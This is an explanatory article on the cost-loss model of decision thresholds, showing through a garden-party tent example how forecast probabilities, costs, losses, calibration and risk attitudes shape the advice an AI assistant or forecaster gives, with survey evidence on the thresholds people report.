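# Fitting AI Advice to Each User's Costs, Losses and Risk Tolerance

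## How a forecast, a cost and a loss make a recommendation

A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an event, such as a 20% chance of frost, instead of a yes or no. People usually look one up to make a decision, such as whether to cover their plants tonight. Anyone turning the forecast into a recommendation, such as a meteorologist or an AI assistant, has to decide how likely the bad outcome must be before advising action. That probability is the action threshold. The simplest theory of this threshold is the cost-loss model, which meteorologists developed in the mid-twentieth century. It explains why the same forecast can call for different advice to different people.

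### The expense table

Suppose someone is planning a garden party and can hire a tent for $300. Without a tent, a storm would cost the host $2,000 in spoiled food and damaged equipment. The $300 is the cost (C), which a person pays for a precaution whether or not the bad event happens. The $2,000 is the loss (L), which a person suffers if the bad event happens without the precaution. The simple model assumes that the tent protects completely. It has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the host hires the tent and whether a storm comes.

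| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Hire the tent | $300 | $300 |
| Go without | $2,000 | $0 |

The host has to pick a row before knowing the column. Hiring the tent costs $300 in both columns, so its expected expense, meaning the average over many such occasions, is $300. If the probability of a storm is p, going without costs $2,000 with probability p and nothing otherwise, so its expected expense is p × $2,000. The two are equal when p × $2,000 = $300, which gives p = 0.15, so the tent is cheaper on average only when the probability of a storm is above 15%.

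The same steps work for any cost C, loss L and probability p, as in Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Acting costs C and not acting costs pL on average, so a person who wants to minimise average expense should act when p exceeds C/L, the cost-loss ratio. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) call pL the risk and say that the precaution should be taken when the risk is greater than C. They add that the loss need not be money. For a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city, the loss includes human suffering, which must still be given a number before the rule can be applied.

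Across 100 parties, each with a 20% chance of a storm, hiring a tent every time costs $30,000. Never hiring one costs about $40,000, because storms will cause a $2,000 loss at about 20 of the parties. Hiring is therefore the right decision each time, even though about 80 of the parties will be dry. Similarly, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that it can be rational for a bank to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

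### Two hosts and one forecast

A neighbour is giving a simpler party on the same day. The tent also costs $300, but a storm would do only $1,000 of damage, so the neighbour's threshold is 300/1,000, or 30%. The forecast is a 20% chance of a storm, so going without a tent would cost the first host $400 on average and the neighbour $200. The first host should hire the tent and the neighbour should not, although both believe the same forecast. Giving them identical advice would leave one of them $100 worse off on average. If the chance of a storm were below 15% or above 30%, the same advice would suit both.

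A forecaster who announces only "storm" or "no storm" cannot serve both hosts. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, assumed that such a forecaster names the likelier outcome, which gives every user a threshold of 50%. On a day with a 40% chance of a storm, both hosts would hear "no storm" when both should hire. Richardson lists ratios far below 50% that researchers have estimated for real decisions: 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for aircraft fuel loads and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. These estimates come from only a handful of studies, but at those ratios every one of these users would want to act on many days when bad weather is unlikely.

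In *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, Wilks objects to yes/no forecasts because the forecaster makes the decision, "usurping the role of the decision makers" without knowing their economic situation. The same objection applies to an assistant that tells someone "you won't need a tent" without having asked about their losses.

### Where the rule came from

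That division of labour between forecaster and user was part of the cost-loss model from early on. According to Wilks, Anders Ångström and E. G. Bilham each derived a similar structure in 1922 for forecasts without probabilities. Jack Thompson proposed the model in 1950 as a consequence of his "principle of calculated risk". That same year, I. I. Gringorten derived an equivalent model while arguing that forecasters and decision makers should keep to their own jobs, and that probabilities would let them do so.

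Two papers then established the model. Wilks credits Thompson's 1952 paper with showing that yes/no forecasts harm some users unless the forecasts are never wrong. Those users would spend less by ignoring the forecasts and either always or never protecting, depending on how common the bad weather is. In 1955, Thompson and Glenn Brier stated the decision rule in the form that Carter repeats: protect when the probability is above C/L, don't when it is below, and do either when the two are equal. Glahn (2004), who had an office down the hall from both men, called the two papers landmarks.

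Official rain probabilities for the whole United States followed in 1965. Allan Murphy, who did more than anyone to develop the theory after that, often argued that forecasts gain value only by changing what people do. In 1966 he showed that the Brier skill score, a standard accuracy score for probability forecasts, equals their average economic value to users whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. No real population has such an even spread, as Richardson's list suggests, so a forecast with a good overall score may still be of little use to a particular person.

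### The same rule in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers usually start from the cost of each kind of mistake. A false positive is acting when the event does not come: a tent on a dry day. A false negative is failing to act when it does. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, derive the threshold in two lines. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the false-positive cost, and holding back has an expected cost of p times the false-negative cost. Setting the two equal gives

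threshold = false-positive cost ÷ (false-positive cost + false-negative cost).

This is the same rule as C/L in a different form. To get from one to the other, take the expense table and subtract the smallest bill in each column from every bill in that column. If there is a storm, the smallest bill the host could have had is $300, so going without was a $1,700 mistake. If there is no storm, the smallest bill is zero, so hiring was a $300 mistake.

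| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Hire the tent | $0 | $300 |
| Go without | $1,700 | $0 |

The subtraction takes the same amount from both actions in a column, so it cannot change the gap between them or the choice. The false-positive cost is C and the false-negative cost is L − C, which add up to L. The formula gives 300/(300 + 1,700), or 15% again, and for the neighbour it gives 300/(300 + 700), or 30%.

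The false-negative cost in the second formula is the loss minus the price of the tent, because a host caught in a storm without a tent has saved that price. It is easy to forget this and use the whole loss, which gives thresholds of 300/2,300, about 13%, for the host and 300/1,300, about 23%, for the neighbour. On a day with a 25% chance of a storm, the neighbour would then pay $300 to avoid an average loss of $250.

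Elkan warns more generally against mixing baselines. He uses a well-known table for bank loans, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults and a cost of 1, the lost profit, to turning away someone who would have repaid. Elkan calls this incoherent because a refused applicant brings the bank the same cash flow whether or not they would have repaid, and he shows that totals computed from the table do not match the change in the bank's assets. He is right about the totals, but the problem does not affect the threshold. With either the published table or a consistent baseline, the bank should refuse a loan once the chance of default passes one in six. A table of mistakes is therefore good enough for choosing an action, but the first kind of table is the one to use for adding up what a season of decisions cost.

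### Calibration

So far, this section has assumed that the stated probability is correct. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities: storms follow on about 20 of every 100 days with a stated chance of 20%, on about 60 of every 100 with a stated chance of 60%, and so on. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain why this matters to someone who acts once a probability reaches a threshold. In their example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and being caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9, so the threshold is 10%. Someone who knew the true chance of rain each day should carry the umbrella at 10% or above, and someone with only an imperfect forecast should follow the same rule, provided that the forecast is calibrated.

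A correct threshold can still produce bad advice if the forecast is poorly calibrated. Suppose the host uses a weather app whose makers lean towards warning people, and storms follow on only 10% of the days for which it shows 20%. The host hires the tent because 20% is above the 15% threshold. Going without would have cost $200 on average, so hiring the tent wastes $100. An app that understates the risk can do more damage. If it shows 10% on days when the real chance is 25%, the host goes without and loses $500 on average, when the tent would have cost $300.

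Neither app harms the neighbour, whose threshold is 30%. The neighbour goes without a tent at 10%, 20% and 25%, and that is the right decision each time. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), a paper on AI agents that face the same decision repeatedly, proves that, in general, a wrong probability causes no loss unless a decision threshold lies between it and the true probability. The paper's example is a failed software test at Mozilla, which may be a fluke or a sign of a real fault.

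- Dismissing the failure costs two hours of a developer's time if the fault was real.
- Withdrawing the latest change costs one hour if the fault was not real.
- Asking a person to look costs fifteen minutes either way.

With these figures, asking a person becomes better than dismissing the failure at a probability of 12.5%, and withdrawing the change becomes better than asking at 75%. If the agent estimates 30% when it should have estimated 50%, it still correctly asks a person. But if it estimates 80% when it should have estimated 70%, it withdraws a change that it should have passed to a person. How accurate the estimate needs to be therefore depends on whose decision it informs.

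Forecasters can often correct miscalibration by relabelling their forecasts, as Richardson describes. If past records show that storms followed 10% of the time when the app showed 20%, its makers can show 10% on such days instead. This requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes. In 1966, official rain probabilities were new and the meteorologist Ed Epstein had no such record, so he thought a stated 50% might mean a real chance anywhere from about 20% to 80%. American forecasters have since built up that record for rain, and Wilks considers their rain forecasts well enough calibrated to use as stated.

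Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where storms come on 20% of days, a forecaster who announced 20% every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but the host would always hire a tent and the neighbour never would, as if there were no forecast. Calibration is also an average over all people or all days. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease predictor that is calibrated for the population as a whole but wrong for a small group of patients with a particular medical history. Advice to those patients would go wrong in the same way as the advice about the host's tent, and the predictor's overall record would not show the error.

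### Probability, stakes and risk attitude

An assistant can give bad advice because it misjudges the chance of a storm or because it misapplies the host's costs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these errors by splitting up regret, the extra expected loss from the action taken compared with the best available action. Suppose the true chance of a storm is 10%, and the host should go without the tent. An assistant that estimates 20% and recommends the tent has applied the costs correctly to a wrong probability. One that estimates 10% and still recommends the tent has the right probability but has misapplied the costs. The regret is $100 in both cases, so the total alone doesn't show which error occurred. An assistant that estimates 20% and advises against the tent makes both errors, but they cancel out, so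 checking only its advice would reveal neither.

The stakes, C and L, have to come from the person or from good knowledge of the person's situation, because skill at forecasting can't supply them. Yamin and colleagues describe a student at risk of dropping out, where unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to step in before a dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. Without the first figure, the threshold can't be calculated, and the right answer in their test is to give the probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

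Even a complete set of figures leaves out a person's risk attitude, which is how much weight they give to bad or widely spread outcomes beyond the average value. Wilks illustrates it with a choice between $1,000 for certain and a coin flip for $2,000 or nothing. The averages are equal, and a person who prefers the certain $1,000 is risk-averse. C/L is the right threshold for someone who cares only about average expense. Caring only about the average makes most sense for a person or firm that faces the same decision many times and can absorb the bad days. A host who would miss the rent because of a $2,000 bill may sensibly want the tent at a forecast probability of 10%. Carter similarly noted that businesses with little capital protect themselves more often than the long-run rule recommends. Richardson thinks most users are probably risk-averse. If so, two hosts with the same tent, the same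 possible damage and the same trusted forecast could still need different advice.

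## Theory: what sets a person's threshold and what a wrong one costs

The harm from a wrong threshold depends on how much the person could have saved by using a forecast. Meteorologists have a standard way to measure that saving.

### What a forecast is worth to one person

If storms come on 20% of days in the host's town and there is no forecast, the host does best to hire a tent for every party, at $300 each. With a perfect forecast, the host would hire a tent only when a storm was coming, which would cost an average of $60 per party. A forecast can therefore save this host at most $240 per party on average.

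Now suppose the local forecast is calibrated but imperfect. It shows a 5% chance of a storm on half of all days and a 35% chance on the other half. The host's threshold is 15%, so the host hires a tent on the 35% days and goes without on the others. The tents cost $150 per party on average and the storms on 5% days cost another $50, which makes $200. The forecast saves the host $100 of a possible $240, or 42%. This fraction is the forecast's relative economic value:

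value = (expense without a forecast − expense with the forecast) ÷ (expense without a forecast − expense with a perfect forecast)

Without a forecast, a user's expense is whatever the cheaper fixed policy costs, either always acting or never acting. Choosing between them requires only the climatology, which is the event's long-run frequency. A perfect forecast has a value of 1, and a forecast that saves nothing has a value of 0.

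The same forecast has a different value for each person. In this table, everyone pays $300 for a tent and only the storm damage differs.

| Storm damage | C/L | No forecast | This forecast | Perfect forecast | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | 4% | $300 | $300 | $60 | 0 |
| $2,000 (the host) | 15% | $300 | $200 | $60 | 0.42 |
| $1,500 | 20% | $300 | $187.50 | $60 | 0.47 |
| $1,000 (the neighbour) | 30% | $200 | $175 | $60 | 0.18 |
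| $750 | 40% | $150 | $150 | $60 | 0 |

The person with $7,500 at stake hires a tent even at 5%, and the person with $750 at stake goes without even at 35%, so the forecast changes neither person's decision. The forecast is most valuable to someone whose cost-loss ratio equals the 20% frequency of storms, because that person has no reason to prefer always hiring a tent to never hiring one. Richardson shows that the value of a yes/no forecast always peaks at this point. The peak value is the share of storms for which people hire tents (87.5% here) minus the share of dry days on which they hire them (about 41%).

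Real forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson examined a single yes/no forecast, made five days ahead, of more than 1 mm of rain during the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, while users below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. Probabilities from an ensemble, a set of model runs with slightly different starting conditions, helped a much wider range of users because each could choose the probability at which to act. For a rarer event, more than 20 mm of rain in a day, almost all the benefit went to users with low ratios. Those who benefited most got about 60% of the possible saving, although the forecast's Brier skill score, which averages over evenly spread ratios, was only 0.06.

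These values hold only if each person uses the right threshold. If the person with $750 at stake follows advice meant for the host and hires a tent on every 35% day, the average expense rises to $168.75, compared with $150 for never hiring. The forecast's value to this person falls to −0.21, although its probabilities are as accurate as before.

### The price of a wrong threshold

Suppose an assistant confuses the host with the neighbour and recommends a tent only at 30% or above. The advice is wrong only when the forecast is between 15% and 30%, because the host should then hire a tent but doesn't. If the forecast probability is p, this mistake costs the host 2,000p − 300 dollars on average. The cost rises steadily from nothing at 15% to $300 at 30%, so it averages $150 over that range. If forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, 15% of them fall in the range, and the wrong threshold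 costs the host an average of $22.50 per forecast.

The same steps work for any loss L, right threshold t* and wrong threshold t. The width of the range is t − t*, and the average mistake within it costs L(t − t*)/2. Multiplying the two gives

cost of a wrong threshold = L(t − t*)²/2 per forecast.

The formula also holds when the threshold is too low. The person then pays for precautions that cost more than the losses they prevent.

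Because the error is squared, small errors are cheap and large ones are expensive.

| Threshold used for the host | Error | Cost per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points | $2.50 |
| 25% | 10 points | $10.00 |
| 30% | 15 points | $22.50 |
| 50% | 35 points | $122.50 |

The bottom row is what happens when a forecaster simply names the likelier outcome and the host acts on it.

The $22.50 is everything the forecast was worth to the host, though it is small next to the $2,000 at risk. When forecasts fall evenly between 0 and 100%, storms come on half of all days, and a host who ignores the forecast should hire a tent every time for $300. A host who follows the forecast with the right threshold, 15%, spends $277.50 on average. With a threshold of 30% the average is $300 again, and with 50% it is $400. Always hiring a tent amounts to a threshold of zero, and a threshold 15 points too low costs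 the host as much as one 15 points too high. With evenly spread forecasts, anyone whose right threshold is below 50% would do better to act every time than to use a threshold more than twice the right one.

These costs affect how much effort should go into elicitation, or finding out a person's threshold. If an assistant's estimates scatter around the host's true 15% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the errors cost $2.50 per forecast on average. Halving the scatter would save less than $2, which may not justify many more questions. But a single rough question that stops the assistant from using 50% would save over $100. Systematic bias adds a cost proportional to its square. Estimates that are consistently 10 points too high cost the host $10 more per forecast, and averaging more of them doesn't reduce that cost.

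A threshold error of a given size costs people more when they have more to lose. Someone who can pay $300 to avoid a $10,000 loss has a threshold of 3%. Using 8% instead costs this person $12.50 per forecast, five times what the same 5-point error costs the host.

Real forecasts are not spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and for severe weather most stated probabilities are low. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) describes them with an exponential curve, in which higher probabilities are steadily rarer. More forecasts then fall near a low threshold, where an error about that threshold can do harm. With such a curve and storms on about 19% of days, using 30% for the host costs about $33 per forecast instead of $22.50. Errors about a high threshold, such as 80%, would cost less than the simple formula gives, because few forecasts come near it.

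### Wealth and utility

The thresholds so far are based on average expense and assume that the tent protects completely. Richardson relaxes both conditions. If the tent leaks and a storm still does $400 of damage, hiring it protects only $1,600 of the $2,000. The threshold becomes the cost of the precaution divided by the part of the loss it can prevent, which is 300/1,600, or about 19%.

To leave average expense behind, Richardson replaces amounts of money with utilities. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a particular person, and it need not rise in step with money. The threshold keeps its form:

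threshold = (utility of no expense − utility of paying C) ÷ (utility of no expense − utility of losing L)

A common choice of utility is the logarithm of a person's wealth, under which losing 10% of one's money hurts a rich person and a poor person equally. Suppose the host has $3,000 in total. Hiring the tent leaves $2,700, and a storm without a tent leaves $1,000. The top of the fraction is ln(3,000/2,700), or 0.105, and the bottom is ln(3,000/1,000), or 1.099, so the threshold is about 9.6% instead of 15%. At a 9.6% chance of a storm, the average damage is $192, so this host is willing to pay $108 more than the average loss to avoid the risk.

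The size of the effect depends on what share of the host's money is at stake. If the host has $30,000, the threshold is 14.6%, close to the 15% of someone who cares only about average expense. If the host has $2,100, a storm would leave them with $100, and the threshold falls to 5.1%.

The formula for the harm from a wrong threshold also works with utilities, so it can measure the harm when an assistant knows the host's costs but ignores the host's wealth. With evenly spread forecasts, using 15% for the host with $3,000 is as bad as losing just under $5 per forecast, much less than the $22.50 for confusing the host with the neighbour. For the host with $2,100, using 15% is as bad as losing about $32 per forecast. So if risk aversion comes from limited wealth, an assistant can nearly ignore it when the loss is modest, but not when the loss would take almost everything the person has.

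### Caring about the worst case

Two people can make the same cautious choice for different reasons. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak imagines Alice and Bob, who would both take a sure $50 over a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something. Standard expected utility theory has to explain both choices by assuming that extra money matters less and less to the person, which is true only of Alice.

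Buchak's alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome of a gamble and adds the possible improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of the improvement:

value of a gamble = utility of worst outcome + r(probability of the better outcome) × (utility of better outcome − utility of worst outcome)

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's main example of a cautious person has r(x) = x², so a 50% chance of something better counts for only 25%. If such a person values money in proportion to its amount, the coin flip for $100 is worth $25 to them.

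If a host has this attitude and values every dollar equally, the worst outcome of going without a tent is −$2,000, and with probability 1 − p the host does $2,000 better than that. Going without a tent is therefore worth −2,000 + 2,000(1 − p)², while hiring one is worth −300 for certain. The two are equal when (1 − p)² = 0.85, which gives a threshold of about 7.8%. A host with both this attitude and logarithmic utility on $3,000 of wealth would hire a tent once the chance of a storm reached 4.9%. In the extreme case, a person looks only at the worst outcome and hires a tent if there is any chance of a storm.

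One argument for separating the two kinds of caution comes from the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose someone would turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, whatever their wealth. Rabin proved that if their only reason is that extra money matters less and less, they must also turn down a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount, even billions. Hardly anyone would refuse the second bet however large the gain, though plenty of people would refuse the first. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, takes the theorem as strong evidence that the shape of utility curves cannot fully explain ordinary levels of risk aversion. Buchak's theory can describe these choices. With r(x) = x², a person refuses the $100 bet but accepts the $1,000 one if the possible gain is above $3,000.

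Weighted-linear utility, a rival theory, gives bad outcomes extra weight according to how bad they are, instead of where they rank. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes it as one candidate for matching AI agents to their users' risk attitudes. In the theory's standard example, an outcome of x dollars has a weight of 1/(1 + x^¼), so poorer outcomes count for more. If x is what the host has left out of $3,000, the threshold is about 12%.

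### Prospect theory

Prospect theory is meant to describe how people actually choose, whereas Buchak's theory and weighted-linear utility are mainly about how a rational person may choose. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman fitted the theory to choices by 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. Over three one-hour sessions, each student compared gambles with a range of certain gains or losses to show how much each gamble was worth to them. The typical student would accept a certain loss of $23 to avoid a 10% chance of losing $200, an average loss of $20. To avoid a 90% chance of losing $200, an average loss of $180, the typical student would accept a certain loss of only $155. So the students were cautious about unlikely losses and took risks to escape likely ones.

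The theory has three features that matter for the tent:

- People judge gains and losses from a reference point, usually how things stand now. A loss of x dollars has a value of −λx^0.88, where λ is the loss-aversion coefficient. The median estimate of λ was 2.25, so a loss hurts a little over twice as much as an equal gain pleases.
- The exponent 0.88 is below 1, so a loss ten times as large feels less than ten times as bad.
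- People act as if small probabilities were larger than they are. For losses, the weight of a probability p is p^δ ÷ (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ), where δ has a median of 0.69.

The host is indifferent when the value of losing $300 for certain equals the weighted value of losing $2,000:

2.25 × 300^0.88 = w(p) × 2.25 × 2,000^0.88

The 2.25 appears on both sides and cancels, because loss aversion weights losses relative to gains and every outcome here is either a loss or zero. This leaves w(p) = 0.15^0.88, or about 0.188. If the host used probabilities at face value, the threshold would be 18.8%, higher than 15%, because the large loss feels less than proportionally bad. But the host gives a probability of about 12% a weight of 0.188, so the host's threshold is about 12%.

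Loss aversion affects the threshold again if the host uses a different reference point. Suppose the host has already set aside $300 for a tent and thinks of that money as spent. Hiring a tent now feels like no change, a dry day without one feels like a $300 gain, and a storm without one feels like a $1,700 loss. The bills are the same, but the host now compares a gain with a loss, so the 2.25 no longer cancels. With the students' median figures, the threshold drops to about 3%, though this is rough because Tversky and Kahneman recommend their weighting formula only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. Still, an assistant could get very different answers from the same host depending on whether it described the tent as an expense or going without one as a saving.

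### Why a threshold may not carry over

An assistant that has seen the host hire a tent at 8% but not at 7% can infer the host's threshold for that party, but not the reason for it. It needs that reason to predict the next decision. The table applies each attitude to the host's party, the neighbour's party and a party with a tenth of the host's costs. Calculations that depend on wealth assume the person has $3,000.

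| Attitude | $300 to avoid $2,000 | $300 to avoid $1,000 | $30 to avoid $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expense only | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| Logarithmic utility | 9.6% | 26% | 14.6% |
| Weighted-linear utility | 12% | 28% | 14.8% |
| Risk-weighted, r(x) = x² | 7.8% | 16% | 7.8% |
| Prospect theory | 12% | 33% | 12% |

Weighted-linear utility and prospect theory give almost the same threshold for the host's party but different thresholds for the other two. Under prospect theory, the same person is more cautious than the average-expense rule at the host's party and bolder than the rule at the neighbour's. The switch comes at a cost-loss ratio of about 24%. Someone who acts at 12% when the rule gives 15% is therefore not necessarily cautious in general, and it would be a mistake to lower all their other thresholds by a fifth.

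Two people can also have the same threshold for different reasons. A host with $2,470 and logarithmic utility hires the tent at 7.8%, just like the host with r(x) = x². If both faced the neighbour's costs, the first would hire at 25% and the second at 16%, so on a day with a 20% chance of a storm only the second would want the tent. Their choices at the first party would not have revealed this difference. Similarly, Clatterbuck and colleagues favour recording what a user values separately from the user's attitude to risk, because two people can make the same choice from different motives.

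It is also unclear whether a person has a single attitude to risk that carries over from one decision to another. Armendt discusses whether the same function r should apply to all of a person's decisions. Tversky and Kahneman found that some kinds of caution were almost unrelated in the students they studied, with correlations averaging 0.05, and concluded that there was no general trait of risk aversion. The evidence is noisy, because a student's answers to the same question in different sessions correlated at only 0.55. Even so, 22 of the 25 students showed the same overall pattern, in which they were cautious about unlikely losses and likely gains but took risks with likely losses and unlikely gains.

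### Warnings that people may ignore

The analysis so far assumes that everyone acts on the advice. Roulston and Smith ask what a forecaster should do if false alarms make people stop listening. In their version of the boy who cried wolf, six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run to help, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. The cost-loss ratio is 60/600, so the boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings could then be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stopped listening after two or three.

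In the model, a forecaster issues a warning when the probability passes a threshold t, and a fraction q of people act on it. Roulston and Smith first assume that forecast probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and that q equals t. Under this assumption, 80% of people act on a warning if the threshold is 80%, but only 10% do if it is 10%. A lower threshold therefore produces warnings on more of the bad days, but fewer people act on each warning.

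The best compromise is easiest to find when the precaution costs almost nothing. Warnings then prevent a loss of L × t(1 − t²)/2 per forecast. Here t is both the threshold and the share of people who comply, and (1 − t²)/2 is the share of forecasts that are above the threshold and followed by the event. Warnings prevent the most loss, 38% of the total, at a threshold of 1/√3, or about 58%. They prevent 15% at a threshold of 15% and 17% at a threshold of 90%.

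When the precaution has a noticeable cost, the best warning threshold is (2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3))/3, where c is the cost-loss ratio. This gives 59% for people with the host's costs and 62% for people with the neighbour's. The two thresholds are nearly the same, even though the first group should act at half the probability the second should, because compliance has the largest effect on the result.

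Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high by the ordinary cost-loss rule. Imperfect compliance might justify it, but the 58% figure depends on the assumption that compliance equals the threshold, which they chose for simplicity and did not measure. They also try a more general formula for compliance, q = t^λ, where t is the threshold and a larger λ means less patience with false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 1% and λ at about 0.2, the best threshold is about 30%, which can cut expenses by more than half compared with warning at 1%. If people have very little patience and the event is rare, the best threshold can be 60% or so, but the saving is below 5% because people respond only to near-certain warnings, which almost never occur. The Met Office's situation is closer to this second case, so the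 model gives only weak support for its 60% threshold.

Roulston and Smith call the relationship between false alarms and compliance poorly understood. They point out that people watch what their neighbours do, and that recent false alarms may matter more than old ones. Finding out how compliance actually changes with false alarms requires experiments, which a later section covers.

A high warning threshold also harms people who would have complied with warnings issued at a lower one. If the host follows every warning but the forecaster warns only at 59%, the formula for a wrong threshold gives a cost of about $197 per forecast. A yes/no forecast therefore assumes both a cost-loss ratio and a certain tolerance for false alarms. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters give only probabilities unless they are prepared to state and defend both assumptions. If an assistant gives the probability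 and the user's threshold along with its advice, the user can more easily recognise a dry day after a 20% forecast as a normal result of following the rule.

### Acting now or waiting for the next forecast

The basic model also leaves out time. In *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020), Jewson, Scher and Messori consider the organiser of a Saturday event who can cancel for a low fee on Thursday or a higher one on Friday, when the forecast will be better. The host has the same problem if the tent costs $240 on Thursday and $300 on Friday.

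Suppose Thursday's forecast for Saturday is a 20% chance of a storm. Going without a tent would cost $400 on average, so under the basic rule the host should hire one now for $240. But the host also knows that Friday's forecast will be either 5% or 35%, with equal chances. If it is 35%, the host will hire a tent for $300. If it is 5%, the host will go without, at an average loss of $100. Waiting therefore costs $200 on average, which is $40 less than hiring on Thursday.

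Jewson and colleagues' general rule is to act on Thursday if

C₂ < p′C₁ + (1 − p′)p̂L

where C₂ is Thursday's price and C₁ is Friday's. The symbol p′ is the chance that Friday's forecast will be high enough to make the person act then, which is 50% for the host. The symbol p̂ is the average chance of bad weather if Friday's forecast is not high enough, which is 5%. Thursday's own 20% does not appear in the rule, but it matters because p′ and p̂ depend on it.

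The host's decision depends heavily on how much the forecast may change. If Friday's forecast were certain to be between 18% and 22%, the host would hire a tent either way and should do so on Thursday for $240. The probability, prices and loss are the same as before, but the right advice is the opposite, so no fixed threshold on Thursday's forecast can give the right advice in both cases.

Forecasters can use past errors to estimate how much a forecast is likely to change. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the change between Thursday and Friday does not help predict the error that remains on Friday, so the variance of Thursday's error equals the variance of Friday's error plus the variance of the change. In the temperature forecasts that Jewson and colleagues used, the errors had standard deviations of 4.21 degrees for the earlier forecast and 3.79 for the later one, so the change had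 a standard deviation of about 1.8 degrees. A computer can use this figure to simulate thousands of possible Friday forecasts, count how many would make the organiser cancel, and so find p′ and p̂.

Jewson and colleagues compared their rule with three simpler ones: always decide on Thursday, always wait until Friday, or apply the basic cost-loss rule on both days. In 10,000 simulated cases, none of the simpler rules did better, whatever the costs. Their rule helped most when acting on Friday cost little compared with the loss and acting on Thursday cost only slightly less.

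The results on real forecasts are weaker. In an earlier version of the paper, Jewson and colleagues tried the rule on summer temperatures in Stockholm and found no clear advantage, possibly because the two forecasts they compared were almost equally accurate. They then tested it on 30 summers using forecasts made 108 and 36 hours ahead, a wide gap chosen to make any benefit easier to see. The new rule did better overall, although the best of the simpler rules beat it for some combinations of costs. *Decide now or wait for the next forecast?* (Messori, Jewson and Scher, 2021) also reported better decisions in most settings, and suggests that forecasters could publish other kinds of information to support such decisions. An assistant that knows the host's costs, wealth and risk attitude still can't tell whether the host should hire the tent now unless it also has some idea of how much tomorrow's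 forecast may differ from today's.

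## Surveys: the probabilities at which people say they would act

The thresholds calculated so far come from assumed costs, losses and attitudes to risk. Several researchers have instead asked people how likely bad weather would have to be before they acted. The answers differ widely between people, as the theory predicts, but they often change much less than they should when the stakes change.

### Picnics, gardens, reservoirs and fruit

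Morss, Lazo and Demuth, in *Understanding the Use of Forecast Uncertainty Information in Decision Making*, analysed answers from 1,465 Americans who took an online survey in November 2006. About half of them imagined a picnic planned for the next day and chose the chance of rain at which they would move it indoors. The others imagined garden plants that a frost would kill and chose the chance of frost at which they would cover the plants. Both groups could choose any multiple of 10% from 10% to 100%, or choose never to act.

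Individual answers varied greatly, but on average people wanted a higher probability before moving the picnic than before covering the plants. Unusually many people chose 10% or 100% for the plants. Morss and colleagues suggest this is because Americans know rain probabilities well but rarely see frost probabilities. The answer options may also have contributed, since anyone who would cover the plants at 5% had to choose 10%.

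Neither question mentioned costs, so people had to imagine how much trouble covering the plants would be and how much they would mind losing them. In the next part of the survey, respondents played either a reservoir manager facing a possible flood or a fruit grower facing a possible frost. They were told that the damage would be $100,000 and that preventing it would cost $10,000 for some respondents and $20,000 for others, so the cost-loss ratio was 10% or 20%.

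Each person saw nine forecasts in random order and decided each time whether to pay for protection. Four of the forecasts put the chance of damaging weather at 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Morss and colleagues set aside 232 people who gave the same answer to all nine forecasts, because they might not have understood the task. The other 1,233 answered as follows.

| Lowest chance at which the person would pay | Share of respondents |
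|---|---|
| 5% | 7% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 40% | 36% |
| Would not pay even at 40% | 23% |
| Answers in no consistent order | 15% |

The table gives ranges, not exact thresholds, because someone who first pays at 40% has a threshold between 20% and 40%. The exclusions also removed people at both ends of the range. If all 232 people meant what they answered, about 32% would not pay even at 40%, and about 9% would pay at 5%.

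Most people seem to have understood the percentages, since 85% gave answers in a consistent order. Random answers would be consistent only about 31% of the time, because just five of the sixteen possible patterns of yes and no are in a consistent order.

The refusals at 40% are harder to explain. At that probability, 37% of the reservoir managers and 25% of the fruit growers refused to pay for protection, although the average damage is $40,000, at least twice the price. Risk aversion would make people pay at lower probabilities. Prospect theory doesn't explain the refusals either, because Tversky and Kahneman's median figures give thresholds of about 6.5% and 18% for the two prices. If forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, a grower who could protect the crop for $10,000 would lose an average of $4,500 per forecast by waiting for a 40% chance of damage.

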